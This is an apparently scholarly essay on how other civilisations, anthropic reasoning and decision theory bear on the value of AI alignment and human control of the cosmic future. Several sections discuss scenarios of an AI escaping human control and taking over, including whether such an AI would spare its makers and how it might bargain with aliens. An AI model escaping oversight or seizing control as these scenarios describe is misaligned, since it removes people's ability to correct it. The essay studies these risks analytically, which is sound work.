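If DiGiovanni is right and *k* is very small, we should treat other civilisations almost exactly as we would have anyway. *k* could be higher, because the argument for cooperating is much the same whatever one's values are, so people with different values may respond to it similarly. But we cannot measure how closely our decisions match those of agents nobody has observed. The argument also has little force for anyone who accepts causal decision theory or cares little about events beyond our reach.

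### What correlation implies for aliens and misaligned AI

Finnveden, in *Implications of ECL*, thinks accepting the argument would give us only slightly less reason to prevent extinction from causes other than AI, since aliens would benefit from some of the space we left. He would be surprised if it justified giving the values of random aliens more than half the weight of our own. If he is right, at least half the value would be lost even if aliens were certain to settle everything in our place.

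Finnveden reaches a similar conclusion about alignment, by which he means giving AI the values its makers intended. If our choices correlate with those of misaligned AIs elsewhere, we have some reason to care about what those AIs want, and an AI that escaped on Earth might at least produce some of what they want. He would be surprised if their values deserved a weight above one half, so alignment work should keep at least half its value. The loss is probably much smaller. AIs differ from us more than evolved aliens do and face different decisions, so the correlation may be slight or absent. Many misaligned AIs may also have no interest in distant regions or may reject this kind of reasoning. Preventing extinction loses some value too, so the balance between the two kinds of work hardly changes.

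Finnveden sees a stronger case for making AI behave better towards other civilisations if alignment fails. Developers could try to avoid giving AI systems spiteful values or an unwillingness to compromise, and to stop early systems from making rash commitments to gain a bargaining advantage. Forethought's *Project Ideas* also recommends this kind of work for the sake of humans, because an AI that had escaped but was not yet sure of winning might accept a settlement that left both sides better off than a fight. Finnveden's multiplier of 1.5 to 10 applies to the work's effects on distant civilisations. He does not estimate the value being multiplied, so the work could still be a low priority.

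Training can also affect whether an AI would cooperate with civilisations it never meets. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* reports that the language model Kimi favoured causal decision theory more after training on these games. An AI that reasoned purely causally would see no point in helping anyone who could neither observe nor affect it.

Finnveden would leave most decisions about such cooperation to future people, who will know more about which values exist elsewhere. For now, he recommends avoiding irreversible mistakes, possibly by keeping early AI systems from thinking about these questions until both they and humans are more competent.

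### Why an AI might spare its makers

An AI that escaped human control might still treat humans well if it thought it might meet other civilisations, because they might judge it by how it had treated its makers. They might see an AI that had killed its makers as a ruthless partner, and either refuse to trade with it or join forces against it. Killing everyone is also irreversible, whereas an AI that spared humans could change its mind later. Even a small chance that aliens existed could be reason enough to spare humans if the AI had to give up very little to do so.

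Soares expects Earth's civilisation to reach a sphere of 35 million billion stars. An AI that left humans the solar system would give up one of them. It could lose more through delay, because it would need nearby material and energy to build its first probes. If sparing Earth made it launch a year later, it would lose about 200 million stars. But if a bad reputation would lose it 1 per cent of its territory, the delay would still be worthwhile provided that sparing humans had more than about a one in 1.7 million chance of preventing that loss.

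Sparing humans would also be a poor signal of an AI's character, because even a ruthless AI could do it with little sacrifice. Neighbours would also find it hard to check from a distance whether the humans were thriving or only pretending to. Some AIs might be able to inspect each other's code instead, although allowing inspection could expose an AI to attack. And if humans seemed likely to build a rival AI or side with an alien one, sparing them could be a much greater sacrifice than a year's delay.

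The neighbours would also have to care how an AI had treated its makers. If competition had filled the universe with AIs that had disposed of their own makers, those AIs would have little reason to punish another for doing the same. An AI that thought its choices were correlated with those of distant AIs might spare its makers without expecting to meet anyone, hoping that the distant AIs would act similarly. Finnveden points out that this works only if someone far away specifically wants civilisations like ours to survive, and wants it more than other things the same resources could provide. He mentions a utopia the size of the solar system as one possible result.

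### Human control or a well-behaved AI

Human control has no special value to other civilisations if an AI from Earth would deal with them equally well. Good dealings would then add the same amount whether humans or the AI had control, so the stake in control would remain 4.5 in the crowded example. If the AI dealt with them so much better than humans that it raised their output by 10 per cent, the extra 4.75 units would exceed the whole loss in Earth's own territory.

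Bostrom thinks the host would care most about how cooperative a new AI was, which depends partly on whether its goals were easy to satisfy. Most humans would rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 per cent chance of a hundred. A civilisation with such preferences is easy to deal with because it can give up a great deal of territory in return for security. An AI that valued every galaxy equally would be indifferent between those two options and have much less room for compromise. Bostrom adds that it may be technically easier to build an AI with modest goals than one that fully shares human wishes. An uncontrolled AI with modest goals could therefore be easier for other civilisations to deal with than humans who valued every galaxy equally.

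The neighbours' goals matter too. Bostrom considers a host consisting mostly of AIs that escaped their makers. If such AIs nearly always end up wanting the same thing, they might welcome another, however greedy. But if their goals differ and compete, they would probably prefer humans to solve alignment and produce a less demanding neighbour.

Civilisations with power-maximising values, which prize growth and resource use for their own sake, would have little to trade with anyone. They might respect a border as long as they stood to lose more than they gained by attacking, but all they would want from Earth is territory and anything else that helped them grow. Treating them well would not lead them to produce more of value, so almost all of Earth's influence would come from how it used its own share of resources.

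Humans need control at the start, because they can make AI cooperative only while they can still decide how to build and train it. Whether they should keep control after that depends partly on how confident they are that they have succeeded. Nobody knows what other civilisations want, so humans' first idea of how a good cosmic citizen behaves will probably be wrong in some respects, and an AI that no longer takes instructions might act on that idea for billions of years.

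## How much of the universe others would claim anyway

Riché's case for putting alignment ahead of survival uses an estimate that other civilisations would take 84 per cent of whatever Earth left unclaimed. Researchers base such estimates on indirect evidence: how long life took to develop on Earth, how long stars last, and the absence of any other civilisation that has reached us or shows up in our telescopes. They also need a rule for what to infer from our own existence, and the choice of rule affects the answer more than the astronomy does.

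### The argument from humanity's early arrival

Hanson's claim that rivals will fill space within about a billion years starts from a model of evolution that the physicist Brandon Carter proposed in 1983. Carter supposed that intelligent life appears only after several steps, some of them very unlikely on any given planet. He calls these steps hard, meaning "against the odds within the allowed time" (*Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, 2007). If intelligent life requires *n* hard steps, the chance that a planet has completed them all rises in proportion to *t*ⁿ, where *t* is how long the planet has been habitable. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as another is a million times as likely to produce intelligent life.

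Hanson and colleagues estimate *n* from Earth's history. In their model, on the rare planets that complete all the hard steps in time, each step takes about equally long on average, however hard it is, and about the same amount of time is left over at the end. Earth will have been habitable for about 5.4 billion years in total, of which about 1.1 billion remain for complex life. That is about a fifth of the total, which suggests four hard steps. But life appeared only about 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable, which suggests twelve or thirteen. Hanson and colleagues use six as a middle estimate and consider anything from three to twelve plausible.

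If they are right, nearly all intelligent life should appear long after today. About 95 per cent of stars outlast the Sun, and the smallest burn for up to 20 trillion years, so life on their planets would have far more time to complete the steps. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99 per cent of advanced life would arise after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

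Hanson and colleagues argue that we arrived early because species like ours had to appear before others filled space. They estimate how often expanding civilisations appear by treating the present as a random draw from the dates on which such civilisations originate. They infer the speed of expansion from the fact that we see none of these civilisations in the sky. Territories that grew slowly would look large from Earth by now, but if a civilisation expands at close to the speed of light, its probes arrive soon after its first light, so few observers see it before it reaches them.

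"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" fits a model which implies that expanding civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe. Under this model, each would eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and our descendants could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years.

### Whether the steps were hard

Carter's original argument began with the coincidence that humans appeared roughly halfway through the Sun's lifetime, when Earth was about 5 billion years old, although evolution and stellar physics seem largely unrelated. Carter reasoned that if intelligent life usually took much less time to evolve, we should find ourselves on a younger Earth. If it usually takes vastly longer than a star lasts, most planets never produce it, and those that do tend to do so late. He therefore concluded that at least one of the steps to intelligent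 life was hard.

In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) suggest that conditions on Earth caused the delay. Humans could not have lived on the early Earth, whose air had almost no oxygen. If complex cells and animals also had to wait for suitable conditions, geology determined when they evolved, and each step may have been quite likely once the conditions were right.

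The usual evidence for hard steps is that some innovations seem to have happened only once. The leading candidates are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and human intelligence. Mills and colleagues offer two other explanations. One is that the evidence of other cases has disappeared. More than a billion years ago, an ancestor of today's plants and algae took in a photosynthetic bacterium, which became a permanent part of its cells. An amoeba called *Paulinella* did much the same about 100 million years ago, although biologists had widely treated the earlier event as unique. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had lived and died out in the distant past, we would almost certainly never have learned of them.

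The other explanation is that the first success prevented others. Early bacteria that released oxygen may have outcompeted later ones that were still evolving the chemistry to do so. The oxygen also destroyed the conditions in which life first arose, so life could not easily have begun again.

Mills and colleagues say they have found a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, but do not claim to have refuted it. They acknowledge that the five candidate steps are spaced fairly evenly through Earth's history, as the model predicts, with gaps that differ by only a factor of two or three.

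If they are right, *n* is small or zero and humans look less early, though our earliness might still need explaining. Hanson and colleagues find that if planets can stay habitable for more than a trillion years and small stars suit life as well as large ones, humans would be among the earliest 1 per cent of advanced life for every number of hard steps they tried. The alternative also makes intelligent life more likely on planets like Earth, which is a reason to expect rivals but would make it harder to explain why none has reached us. The challenge therefore weakens Hanson and colleagues' estimates more than their conclusion that others exist.

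Another objection to that belief is stronger. Tristan Cook's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (2022), written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, finds that Hanson and colleagues compare humanity with two different groups. They infer that there were several hard steps by comparing Earth with planets that are habitable for about as long, but they argue that humans are early by comparing us with all civilisations, including any on planets that last for trillions of years.

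The argument doesn't work if we compare ourselves with the same group throughout. Among planets like Earth, we are not especially early, because star formation is declining and nearly all life on such planets will have appeared within about 50 billion years. Among all civilisations, our early arrival is puzzling only if civilisations require many hard steps and some planets are very long-lived. But then almost every civilisation would be on a long-lived planet, so our being on a short-lived one is evidence against that combination. Cook concludes that if we compare ourselves with all civilisations that have not yet expanded, we should be about 85 per cent confident that Earth's descendants will never meet an expanding civilisation.

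We could also include the inhabitants of expanding civilisations in the comparison. If such civilisations are going to fill the universe, nearly everyone who ever lives will belong to one, so it would be surprising that we don't. With them included, Cook's middle set of assumptions gives an 89 per cent chance that Earth is alone in the observable universe.

### The possibility that life is very rare

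The philosopher Joe Carlsmith favours a simpler explanation for why we see no sign of aliens, which is that life is very rare. If so, there need not be a deadline, and we may have the reachable universe to ourselves.

Biologists know little about how life begins, which supports this reading. The standard way to estimate the number of civilisations is the Drake equation, which multiplies the rate at which stars form by the fraction with planets, the fraction of suitable planets where life begins, and so on. People who use a single best guess for each factor often get a large number. But their estimate of the chance that life begins on a suitable planet could be wrong by tens of orders of magnitude. When Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord used the full range of uncertainty for every factor, they found a 52 per cent chance that humans are alone in the Galaxy and a 38 per cent chance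 that humans are alone in the observable universe.

In *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, Baak and Snoek (2026) object that this calculation leaves out the one civilisation we know about. If theory predicts an average of *x* civilisations in the observable universe, the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−*x*). That chance falls below 5 per cent when *x* is less than 0.051, so they exclude any smaller value. In their reproduction of the calculation, 26 per cent of the possibilities had an average below one. This exclusion cuts that share to 2.4 per cent.

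However, this assumes that civilisations could have evolved only in the observable universe. Measurements suggest that the whole universe is far larger, and perhaps infinite. In a large enough universe, a few civilisations would exist even if *x* were 10^−20, and each would observe no civilisation but its own. Our existence would then be unsurprising, and whether it is still evidence that life is common depends on how we should reason about being one of those few.

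### How few launches would fill the universe

The model in Kipping's 2026 paper makes no assumptions about how life evolves. For any given galaxy, it calculates how many launches, on average, were early enough and near enough for their self-copying probes to have reached it by now. If that average is *X*, the chance that no probe has arrived is exp(−*X*), so the fraction of the universe already filled is 1 − exp(−*X*). *X* is proportional to the number of launches.

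Half the universe is full when *X* is about 0.69. Kipping's figure of one launch per million galaxies, for probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light, assumes that launches became possible 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang. If they became possible only after 7.3 billion years, filling half the universe takes one launch per 240,000 galaxies. For probes travelling at almost the speed of light, one launch per billion galaxies is enough.

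The universe also fills abruptly as the number of launches rises. The table below applies Kipping's formula to probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light, with the earlier starting date. The last column shows the number of civilisations in unfilled space as a percentage of the maximum possible. It assumes, as Kipping does at one point, that civilisations like ours are common in proportion to launches.

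| One launch per | Universe filled by now | Civilisations in unfilled space |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million galaxies | 0.7% | 2% |
| 10 million galaxies | 7% | 18% |
| 1 million galaxies | 50% | 94% |
| 700,000 galaxies | 63% | 100% |
| 100,000 galaxies | 99.9% | 2% |

A thousandfold increase in probe launches takes the universe from almost empty to almost full. Estimates of how often life begins vary by a much larger factor, so without further evidence we should expect either that almost nobody has launched probes or that so many have that almost no space is left.

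### Why an unclaimed Earth does not settle the matter

Nobody has claimed the solar system, but most of the universe could still be full. New species could evolve only in unclaimed space, so even if 99.9 per cent of the universe were full, every new species would find its own region unclaimed. A large enough universe would still contain some such species.

One way to handle this is to use the self-sampling assumption, under which we reason as though we had been picked at random from all the observers who actually exist in some group. If the group includes only species in unclaimed space, finding ourselves there is no evidence about how much of the universe is full. With a different group it might be strong evidence, as in Cook's calculations, but there is no agreed way to choose the group.

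Under the self-indication assumption, one's existence favours hypotheses on which more observers like oneself exist. Such observers are few both in an almost empty universe, where civilisations seldom arise, and in an almost full one, where they have nowhere to arise. Their number is highest when *X* is 1, at which point 63 per cent of the universe is already full. The assumption therefore makes the apparent accident likely. It implies that other civilisations are about as common as they could be without making our own empty surroundings improbable.

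Many people distrust this rule because it can make us nearly certain of a theory without any observation. If two theories were equally well supported and one implied a trillion times as many people like us, the rule would make that theory a trillion times as likely as the other. But the rule treats our existence as ordinary evidence. If we picked a planet at random and found life there, we would reasonably conclude that life was probably common.

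### Finnveden's simulation

In 2019, Finnveden combined the self-indication assumption with a simulation to estimate how much space other civilisations would leave for Earth. The main unknown is the fraction of Earth-like planets that ever produce an intergalactic civilisation. Finnveden began with a very wide range of values for this fraction and deliberately assumed that life is probably extremely rare, with a median of one origin per 10^100 planets.

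He calculated that civilisations expanding at 80 per cent of the speed of light could have reached our galaxy by now from about 17 million billion Earth-like planets. None has arrived, so the fraction of these planets that produce such civilisations is almost certainly no higher than 10^−15. The self-indication assumption makes very small fractions unlikely too, because they imply so few civilisations like ours. The most likely fraction is about one planet in 18 million billion. If that is right, about one civilisation on average would have reached us by now, the same balance as in Kipping's model.

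Finnveden then simulated a sphere 40 billion light years in radius, in which civilisations appear at random and each place goes to whoever gets there first. He compared when they reached each place with when probes leaving Earth today would arrive. On average, others took 95 per cent of the reachable universe before Earth's probes would get there. Of the 5 per cent that Earth would reach first, others would eventually have taken 64 per cent, and 36 per cent would have stayed empty. Finnveden's summary gives the split as around 70 to 30, but the simulation's result was 64 per cent, which is the figure Riché uses.

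The space that only Earth would ever use is therefore 36 per cent of 5 per cent, or 1.8 per cent of the reachable universe. This average depends heavily on scenarios where civilisations are unusually rare, which are less likely but would give Earth much more territory. At the median value for how common civilisations are, Earth would get only 0.5 per cent of the reachable universe, and others would eventually have taken almost all of that anyway.

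The estimate does not depend on how fast probes travel, provided they can regain speed along the way. If they moved ten times as fast, they could have reached us from a thousand times as many planets, but the absence of visitors would then imply that civilisations were a thousand times rarer, which cancels out the extra speed. The estimate depends more on timing. If habitable planets formed early and produced civilisations quickly, the recovery fraction falls to 49 per cent. If the planets formed late and life developed slowly, more rivals are appearing around now, and the fraction rises to 81 per cent. When a reader questioned the numbers, Finnveden said he was willing to believe a range of about 30 to 95 per cent.

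### What the 64 and 84 per cent measure

Cook's model is more complex than Finnveden's and varies eight unknown quantities, including the number of hard steps, how long planets can stay habitable, how fast civilisations expand and what fraction of them ever do. Under the self-indication assumption, it still gives less than a 0.1 per cent chance that Earth is alone in the observable universe, whether Cook starts from optimistic or pessimistic assumptions about life.

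In a world that the self-indication assumption makes especially likely, about 7,000 expanding civilisations appear in a volume the size of the observable universe. If Earth's civilisation expanded, it would end up with about 0.1 per cent of the region it could influence. Only about 2.5 per cent of civilisations like ours ever expand in this world. The assumption makes such worlds likely because civilisations that stay at home leave room for others to evolve, so more civilisations can exist. Anyone who accepts the assumption should therefore expect that Earth's civilisation will probably never expand.

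Riché derived a recovery fraction of 64 per cent from Finnveden's model and one of 84 per cent from Cook's. Riché obtained the second figure, which Cook did not publish, by measuring areas on one of Cook's graphs, so it is less exact than it looks.

Both percentages are averages over possible worlds, weighted by how probable each world is, how many exact copies of us it contains, and how much territory a civilisation from Earth would win there. The 84 per cent is therefore neither the probability that aliens exist nor the proportion of the universe they will hold.

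The weights make a large difference, as Riché's results show.

| How worlds are weighted | From Finnveden's model | From Cook's model |
|---|---|---|
| By probability and territory, ignoring copies | Below 1% | Below 50% |
| By probability, copies and territory | 64% | 84% |
| By probability and copies, ignoring territory | Slightly above 64% | 90% |

When the weights ignore copies, the result depends on the initial assumptions about biology. Finnveden assumed that life was probably extremely rare, so others would recover almost nothing. Cook's middle assumptions gave roughly even odds that an average region the size of the observable universe would produce at least one civilisation, which allows for a much higher figure. When the weights include copies, these assumptions matter much less, so two quite different models produce fairly similar results.

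Riché mentions two further adjustments. If humans died out, another intelligent species might evolve on Earth in the billion years or more that the planet stays habitable, and its civilisation could take over much of the same territory. But stars would burn out before a later civilisation reached them. Riché's rough guess is that this would lower the figure from 84 per cent to about 79.

### Why decision theory changes the answer

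Which row of the table to use depends largely on which decision theory one accepts. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that Earth's civilisation could have the whole reachable universe, and an 80 per cent chance that rivals would leave it only 5 per cent. On causal decision theory, the empty world contributes 0.20 to the expected stake and the crowded world contributes 0.04. Five sixths of the expected stake therefore lies in the empty world, even though the crowded world is four times as likely. The result is similar to that of the earlier example with even odds.

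This also lowers the recovery fraction that a causal decision theorist should use. If others would recover 84 per cent of Earth's share in the crowded world and nothing in the empty one, the average weighted by territory is 14 per cent.

Evidential decision theory gives crowded worlds more weight. In a very large universe, a crowded world contains many more civilisations like ours than an empty one does. If our choice is good evidence of what they will choose, the stake in the crowded world includes all their territories. The table shows how this affects the example.

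| Civilisations like ours in the crowded world, for each one in the empty world | Contribution of the empty world | Contribution of the crowded world | Average recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equivalent to causal reasoning) | 0.20 | 0.04 | 14% |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 42% |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 67% |
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 40 | 84% |

If the crowded world has twenty times as many civilisations as the empty one, and each holds 5 per cent of a region, their combined territory equals the total in the empty world. The two worlds then count in proportion to their probabilities. The ratio could be much higher than twenty. If life in the empty world is so rare that only one region in a billion contains anyone, the crowded world could have billions of times as many civilisations like ours. Evidential reasoning then gives the empty world almost no weight, even if it is much more probable.

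Riché's figures rely on a modest form of evidential reasoning, which treats our choices as evidence only about what exact copies of us would choose. It is hard to deny that an exact copy in the same situation would choose as we do. But the figures also require a universe large enough to contain such copies. Cook cites an estimate by the physicist Max Tegmark that the nearest identical copy of a person is 10^(10^29) metres away. Causal decision theorists can accept that the copies exist and still ignore them, because nothing we do could affect anyone at that distance.

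A causal decision theorist can still reach the higher figures by accepting the self-indication assumption, which multiplies each world's probability by the number of observers like us. Evidential reasoning instead multiplies the stake by the number of agents who match us, which has the same effect on expected value if the two numbers rise together. Someone who did both would count the copies twice. Riché's low figures therefore apply to people who reason causally and also reject the self-indication assumption.

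Values also matter. For an average utilitarian, the influence of Earth's civilisation depends on its share of everything that expanding civilisations hold. Crowded worlds have more civilisations like ours, but each holds a smaller share, so the two effects largely cancel out. Cook finds that an average utilitarian who uses evidential reasoning should act as though Earth were probably alone. Even a total utilitarian should do so if civilisations that meet would almost certainly fight over all the territory, because such wars would waste so much of what is at stake in crowded worlds.

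Riché suggests that people who are unsure which decision theory is correct may end up following evidential decision theory, because it counts so many more agents that its stakes overwhelm those of its rival. But this assumes that a unit of value means the same in both theories. By the same reasoning, any theory could dominate if its stakes were set high enough. A more cautious approach is to weight each theory by its plausibility. In the example with twenty times as many civilisations, a person who found the two equally plausible might use a recovery fraction of about 40 per cent, midway between 14 and 67.

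### What could settle the question

For many people, the most informative discovery would be whether advanced life can develop around red dwarfs, the small stars that last for trillions of years. If it can, our early arrival around a star like the Sun is puzzling, and anyone who uses the self-sampling assumption has a strong reason to expect rivals. If it can't, they lose most of their reason to expect a deadline. The discovery would make little difference to someone who accepts the self-indication assumption, since they should expect rivals either way.

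Traces of ancient life on Mars would help to test Carlsmith's reading, provided that life began independently of life on Earth. Two origins in one planetary system would show that life begins easily. Civilisations could then be very rare only if some later step was hard. Fossils of complex cells or animals from a separate line of descent would support Mills and colleagues' view that the later steps were not hard either.

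Searching for the civilisations themselves is less promising. One survey of about 100,000 galaxies found none in which a civilisation was using more than 85 per cent of the starlight. A clear sighting would prove that rivals exist, but we would learn very little from continuing to see none, because we should expect that even if rivals exist. In the crowded world with 7,000 civilisations described above, the chance that light from one reaches us in the next hundred years is about one in twenty million.

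Civilisations run by AI might also be hard to notice. Ivliev (2026) argues in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* that they would probably expand through small machines that used local materials slowly. A ten-kilogram probe would need only about 12.5 gigawatt-hours to reach 1 per cent of the speed of light. If expansion is usually this quiet, the lack of enormous engineering projects in distant galaxies is weak evidence that nobody is there, and searching for old probes in the solar system would be a better test. Finding one could mean that another civilisation reached Earth's supposed share of the universe long ago.

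Neither these observations nor even a complete map of every civilisation in the reachable universe would show whether a person should count the choices of distant copies as part of what is at stake. But that dispute would matter much less for this question once we knew where the rivals were and how fast they were spreading, because we could then calculate directly how much of Earth's share they would take.

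## Whether competition favours AI-run civilisations, and whether a share can be held

People who expect AI-run civilisations to fill the universe usually point to competition. They think a civilisation that keeps its founders in charge will be slower or weaker than one that doesn't, and will lose. If they are right, human control is worth little, however well humans would govern, because it cannot last. But human control may be less of a disadvantage than they suppose, or it may be a serious disadvantage only until Earth's territory is secure.

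### Uncompetitive workers, competitive values

In his July 2025 talk *Can Goodness Compete?*, Carlsmith accepts half of this argument. He grants that human workers will not be able to compete with AI, but he thinks human values can still direct the work. He describes a person whose AI assistant earns money, fights wars and provides protection, then gives the person the proceeds to spend. Such an assistant might be just as competitive as an AI that worked for itself. He admits that this picture is strange and that values and abilities may not be so easy to separate.

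Competition between workers therefore explains why AI would do a civilisation's work, but not why AI would direct it. Competition would favour AI direction only if human values were a handicap even when the best AI serves them. Carlsmith describes two ways this could happen. Good values may be harder to give to an AI than a goal that is easy to measure, such as getting people to click on things. Better alignment techniques could remove that handicap. Good values may also rule out the winning strategy, and this handicap would remain even if everyone could give AI exactly the values they wanted.

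### Copying a rival's strategy

Under the strategy-stealing assumption, good values have no built-in disadvantage of this kind. The AI researcher Paul Christiano took the name from the mathematics of games. Carlsmith explains the idea with a utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, and an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. Both need resources first, and the utilitarian can get them in any way the AI can, whether by building factories, striking bargains or fighting wars. They act differently only at the end, when one turns its resources into happiness and the other into paperclips. So if they start with equal resources, neither should expect to win more than the other.

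Carlsmith thinks the assumption may well be false. A civilisation that refuses to lie or to exploit anyone cannot copy a rival that wins by doing so. Copying may also mean giving up part of what the civilisation was competing for, as it would if the most productive economy involved a great deal of suffering. The success of liberal democracies is only slightly reassuring, because the evidence covers only about a century and a tiny sample of possible political systems.

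Humans are also fragile, while a paperclip-making AI has nobody to protect. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* gives the example of an AI that makes the atmosphere unbreathable. Humans would have to spend enormous amounts on sealed habitats, and the AI would not. This is a severe disadvantage while both sides share a planet, but it shrinks as a civilisation expands. Protecting Earth takes no more resources when its civilisation holds more galaxies, and the nearest border might be hundreds of millions of light years away. The disadvantage would stay large only if humans insisted on living throughout their territory.

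Another possible disadvantage is the need to devote resources to preventing value drift, the gradual change of a civilisation's values as one generation of minds replaces another. An agent that doesn't care what its successors want can use those resources for other things. Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives reasons to think the amount needed could be small. AI systems need not age or die, they could store a detailed record of their values with digital error correction, and their makers could restore an earlier version if the values changed. Human control takes more resources than preserving a fixed set of values in this way, because humans must also be able to revise their goals, and distant probes would have to wait for instructions or act without them.

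Cautious people may also lose to reckless ones. One comment under Carlsmith's talk suggests that a race to launch probes would penalise anyone who stopped to reflect. The penalty is tiny between distant civilisations, since Earth would lose only a few millionths of its territory if it spent a thousand years thinking. But it could be decisive between two groups on Earth.

These examples do not show that good values usually lose. An audience member pointed out that bad values can bring handicaps too, and Carlsmith agreed that he had been free to choose rivals for which the assumption fails. Some possible set of values probably has an advantage over ours, but competition may never produce it. There is also no single scale of competitiveness. Carlsmith notes that a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land.

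### Rivals that enjoy the race

Among rivals, Carlsmith worries most about power-maximisers, which want growth for its own sake. Suppose a civilisation could reach the next galaxy 1 per cent faster by burning most of the galaxy it was in. A paperclip maker would refuse if it could, because it wants the galaxy for paperclips, but a power-maximiser would do it willingly. A utilitarian could copy this strategy only by destroying the resources it hoped to use.

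In the wasteful race that Hanson described, the colonists would all prefer to go slower, so an agreement to slow down would benefit everyone. A power-maximiser, by contrast, has no reason to sign one. Carlsmith compares showing restraint towards such a rival to cooperating with a leopard.

Pure power-maximisers may never exist, but competition could push other agents in their direction. Agents that come to value power for its own sake may gain slightly more of it than those that want it only as a means, and over many generations that difference could add up. But any advantage in speed is limited. If a civilisation's probes already travel at 99.5 per cent of the speed of light, a rival's can be only about half a per cent faster, however much energy it uses. Power-maximisers might still launch new probes sooner after each landing, but that matters little if probes fly directly to distant galaxies.

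On Earth, people could try to stop power-maximisers from arising by forbidding anyone to create agents with such values, or by limiting space colonisation, reproduction and the growth of military power. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require much of this, but he also finds it frightening. He recalls the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so they could not overthrow him. A government strong enough to prevent every dangerous kind of competition could also become a tyranny or end progress.

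No such government could restrain aliens. An audience member asked Carlsmith what would happen if a civilisation limited its own competitiveness and then met fully grown power-maximisers. He answered that the civilisation would lose or be drawn into arms races and other waste. He doubts that such a meeting will happen, because he expects life to be very rare. But if competing AI-run civilisations do fill the universe, the outcome depends on whether the stronger side could take territory that others had settled.

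### Why distance may protect a share

A reader replying to Carlsmith's talk argues that power-maximisers probably could not seize what others hold, because attackers would have to send their forces a very long way, while defenders could protect themselves with a small fraction of their resources. The reader thinks it about 80 per cent likely that defence has the advantage, and so estimates that leaving power-maximisers entirely unchecked would lose about 20 per cent of the future's expected value.

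The 20 per cent figure assumes that power-maximisers would take everything where attack has the advantage and nothing where defence does. This underestimates how much power-maximisers from Earth could take, because they could reach most galaxies first and then hold them where defence has the advantage. The estimate is more reasonable for aliens, whose distance from Earth limits how much they can settle before anyone from Earth arrives.

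The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) gives the fullest argument for defence dominance. He imagines a war between two civilisations that have reached the limits of technology, one controlling all of the Milky Way and the other all of Andromeda, 2.5 million light years away. The attacker has three kinds of weapon.

The most powerful of these weapons is a laser that draws on the energy of many stars. Millidge estimates its power at about 10^35 watts, enough to tear Earth apart in about a thousandth of a second. (He gives ten microseconds, but his own figures imply the longer time.) The target would have no warning, because no signal could outrun the beam. But the attacker would be aiming at targets as they were 2.5 million years ago, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. The attacker could predict a star's movement over those five million years, but a habitat that changes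 course at random could be anywhere in an enormous volume of space.

Such a laser would also be harder to build than Millidge suggests. He mentions apertures thousands of kilometres across, but diffraction would make an infrared beam from one of these millions of kilometres wide by the time it arrived. To focus the beam on a target a few hundred kilometres wide, the attacker would need an array about half as wide as the distance from Earth to the Sun. *SPACE-WARFARE-ANALYSIS*, an unsigned critique of the physics, rejects several of Millidge's steps but judges his conclusion probably right.

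The attacker could instead fire projectiles that steer towards their targets as they approach. These travel slower than light, so a defender who saw them launched at 90 per cent of light speed would have about 280,000 years' warning. The defender would only need to blind a projectile's sensors with a laser and push it slightly off course, which would take far less energy than the attacker spent on launching it. The projectile would then almost certainly hit nothing.

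Invasion ships have a worse problem, because they must carry fuel to slow down, and their exhaust would reveal them for thousands of years before they arrived. Any that survived would face an established civilisation with its industry close at hand, while their own supplies were millions of light years away.

Millidge concludes that an attacker would probably use more resources than it gained by conquering a galaxy. Even an AI that only wanted paperclips would end up with more of them if it stayed at home. Whoever settles a galaxy first will therefore probably keep it. Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, who presents the same analysis, infers that the division of the universe will depend almost entirely on a relatively brief settlement phase.

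The protection is much weaker at short distances. Between neighbouring solar systems, attackers' information would be only years or centuries old, and Millidge gives defenders only a small advantage. If humans and an escaped AI each held half of the Milky Way, neither could rely on distance for safety. A young civilisation is even more exposed. Earth's orbit is predictable, so an advanced civilisation in a nearby galaxy could aim at it from millions of light years away. Wiblin thinks an attack in the next thousand years is unlikely, because life on Earth has been visible for a very long time and nobody has destroyed it.

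### What defence might cost

Defence dominance means that holding territory takes few resources, but holding it while also using it well may take many more. The most efficient structures may be easy to attack. A shell of solar collectors must stay near its star, and a mind that thinks quickly needs its parts close together. The defenders Millidge describes would take their stars apart for fuel and scatter it among billions of habitats on irregular paths. He says attacking them would be like trying to "punch holes in a fog". But these habitats would use energy less efficiently, and messages between them would take longer.

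In the small model of the stakes, this lowers the value per unit but leaves Earth's share unchanged. If scattering reduced every civilisation's output by a quarter, the stake in human control would also fall by a quarter, from 4.5 to about 3.4 in the crowded example. An escaped AI would need the same protection, so human control would still produce ten times as much value as the AI.

Power-maximisers might also attack when they would not gain from it. Millidge allows for "irrational" attackers who would bombard a neighbour for ever. A civilisation that valued growth would not do this, because it would grow faster by using the energy at home. One that valued consumption for its own sake might, since, as Carlsmith says, it would love building weapons.

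A small civilisation would then need a large defensive advantage. Suppose Earth had 5 units of resources and the other civilisations had 95, and they used a tenth of theirs to attack Earth. If defeating an attack took a tenth of the resources used to make it, Earth would need 0.95 units, or 19 per cent of its total. If it took a thousandth, Earth would need about 0.2 per cent. Most of the others would be too far away to join in, so this is close to a worst case, but it shows that a moderate advantage might not be enough.

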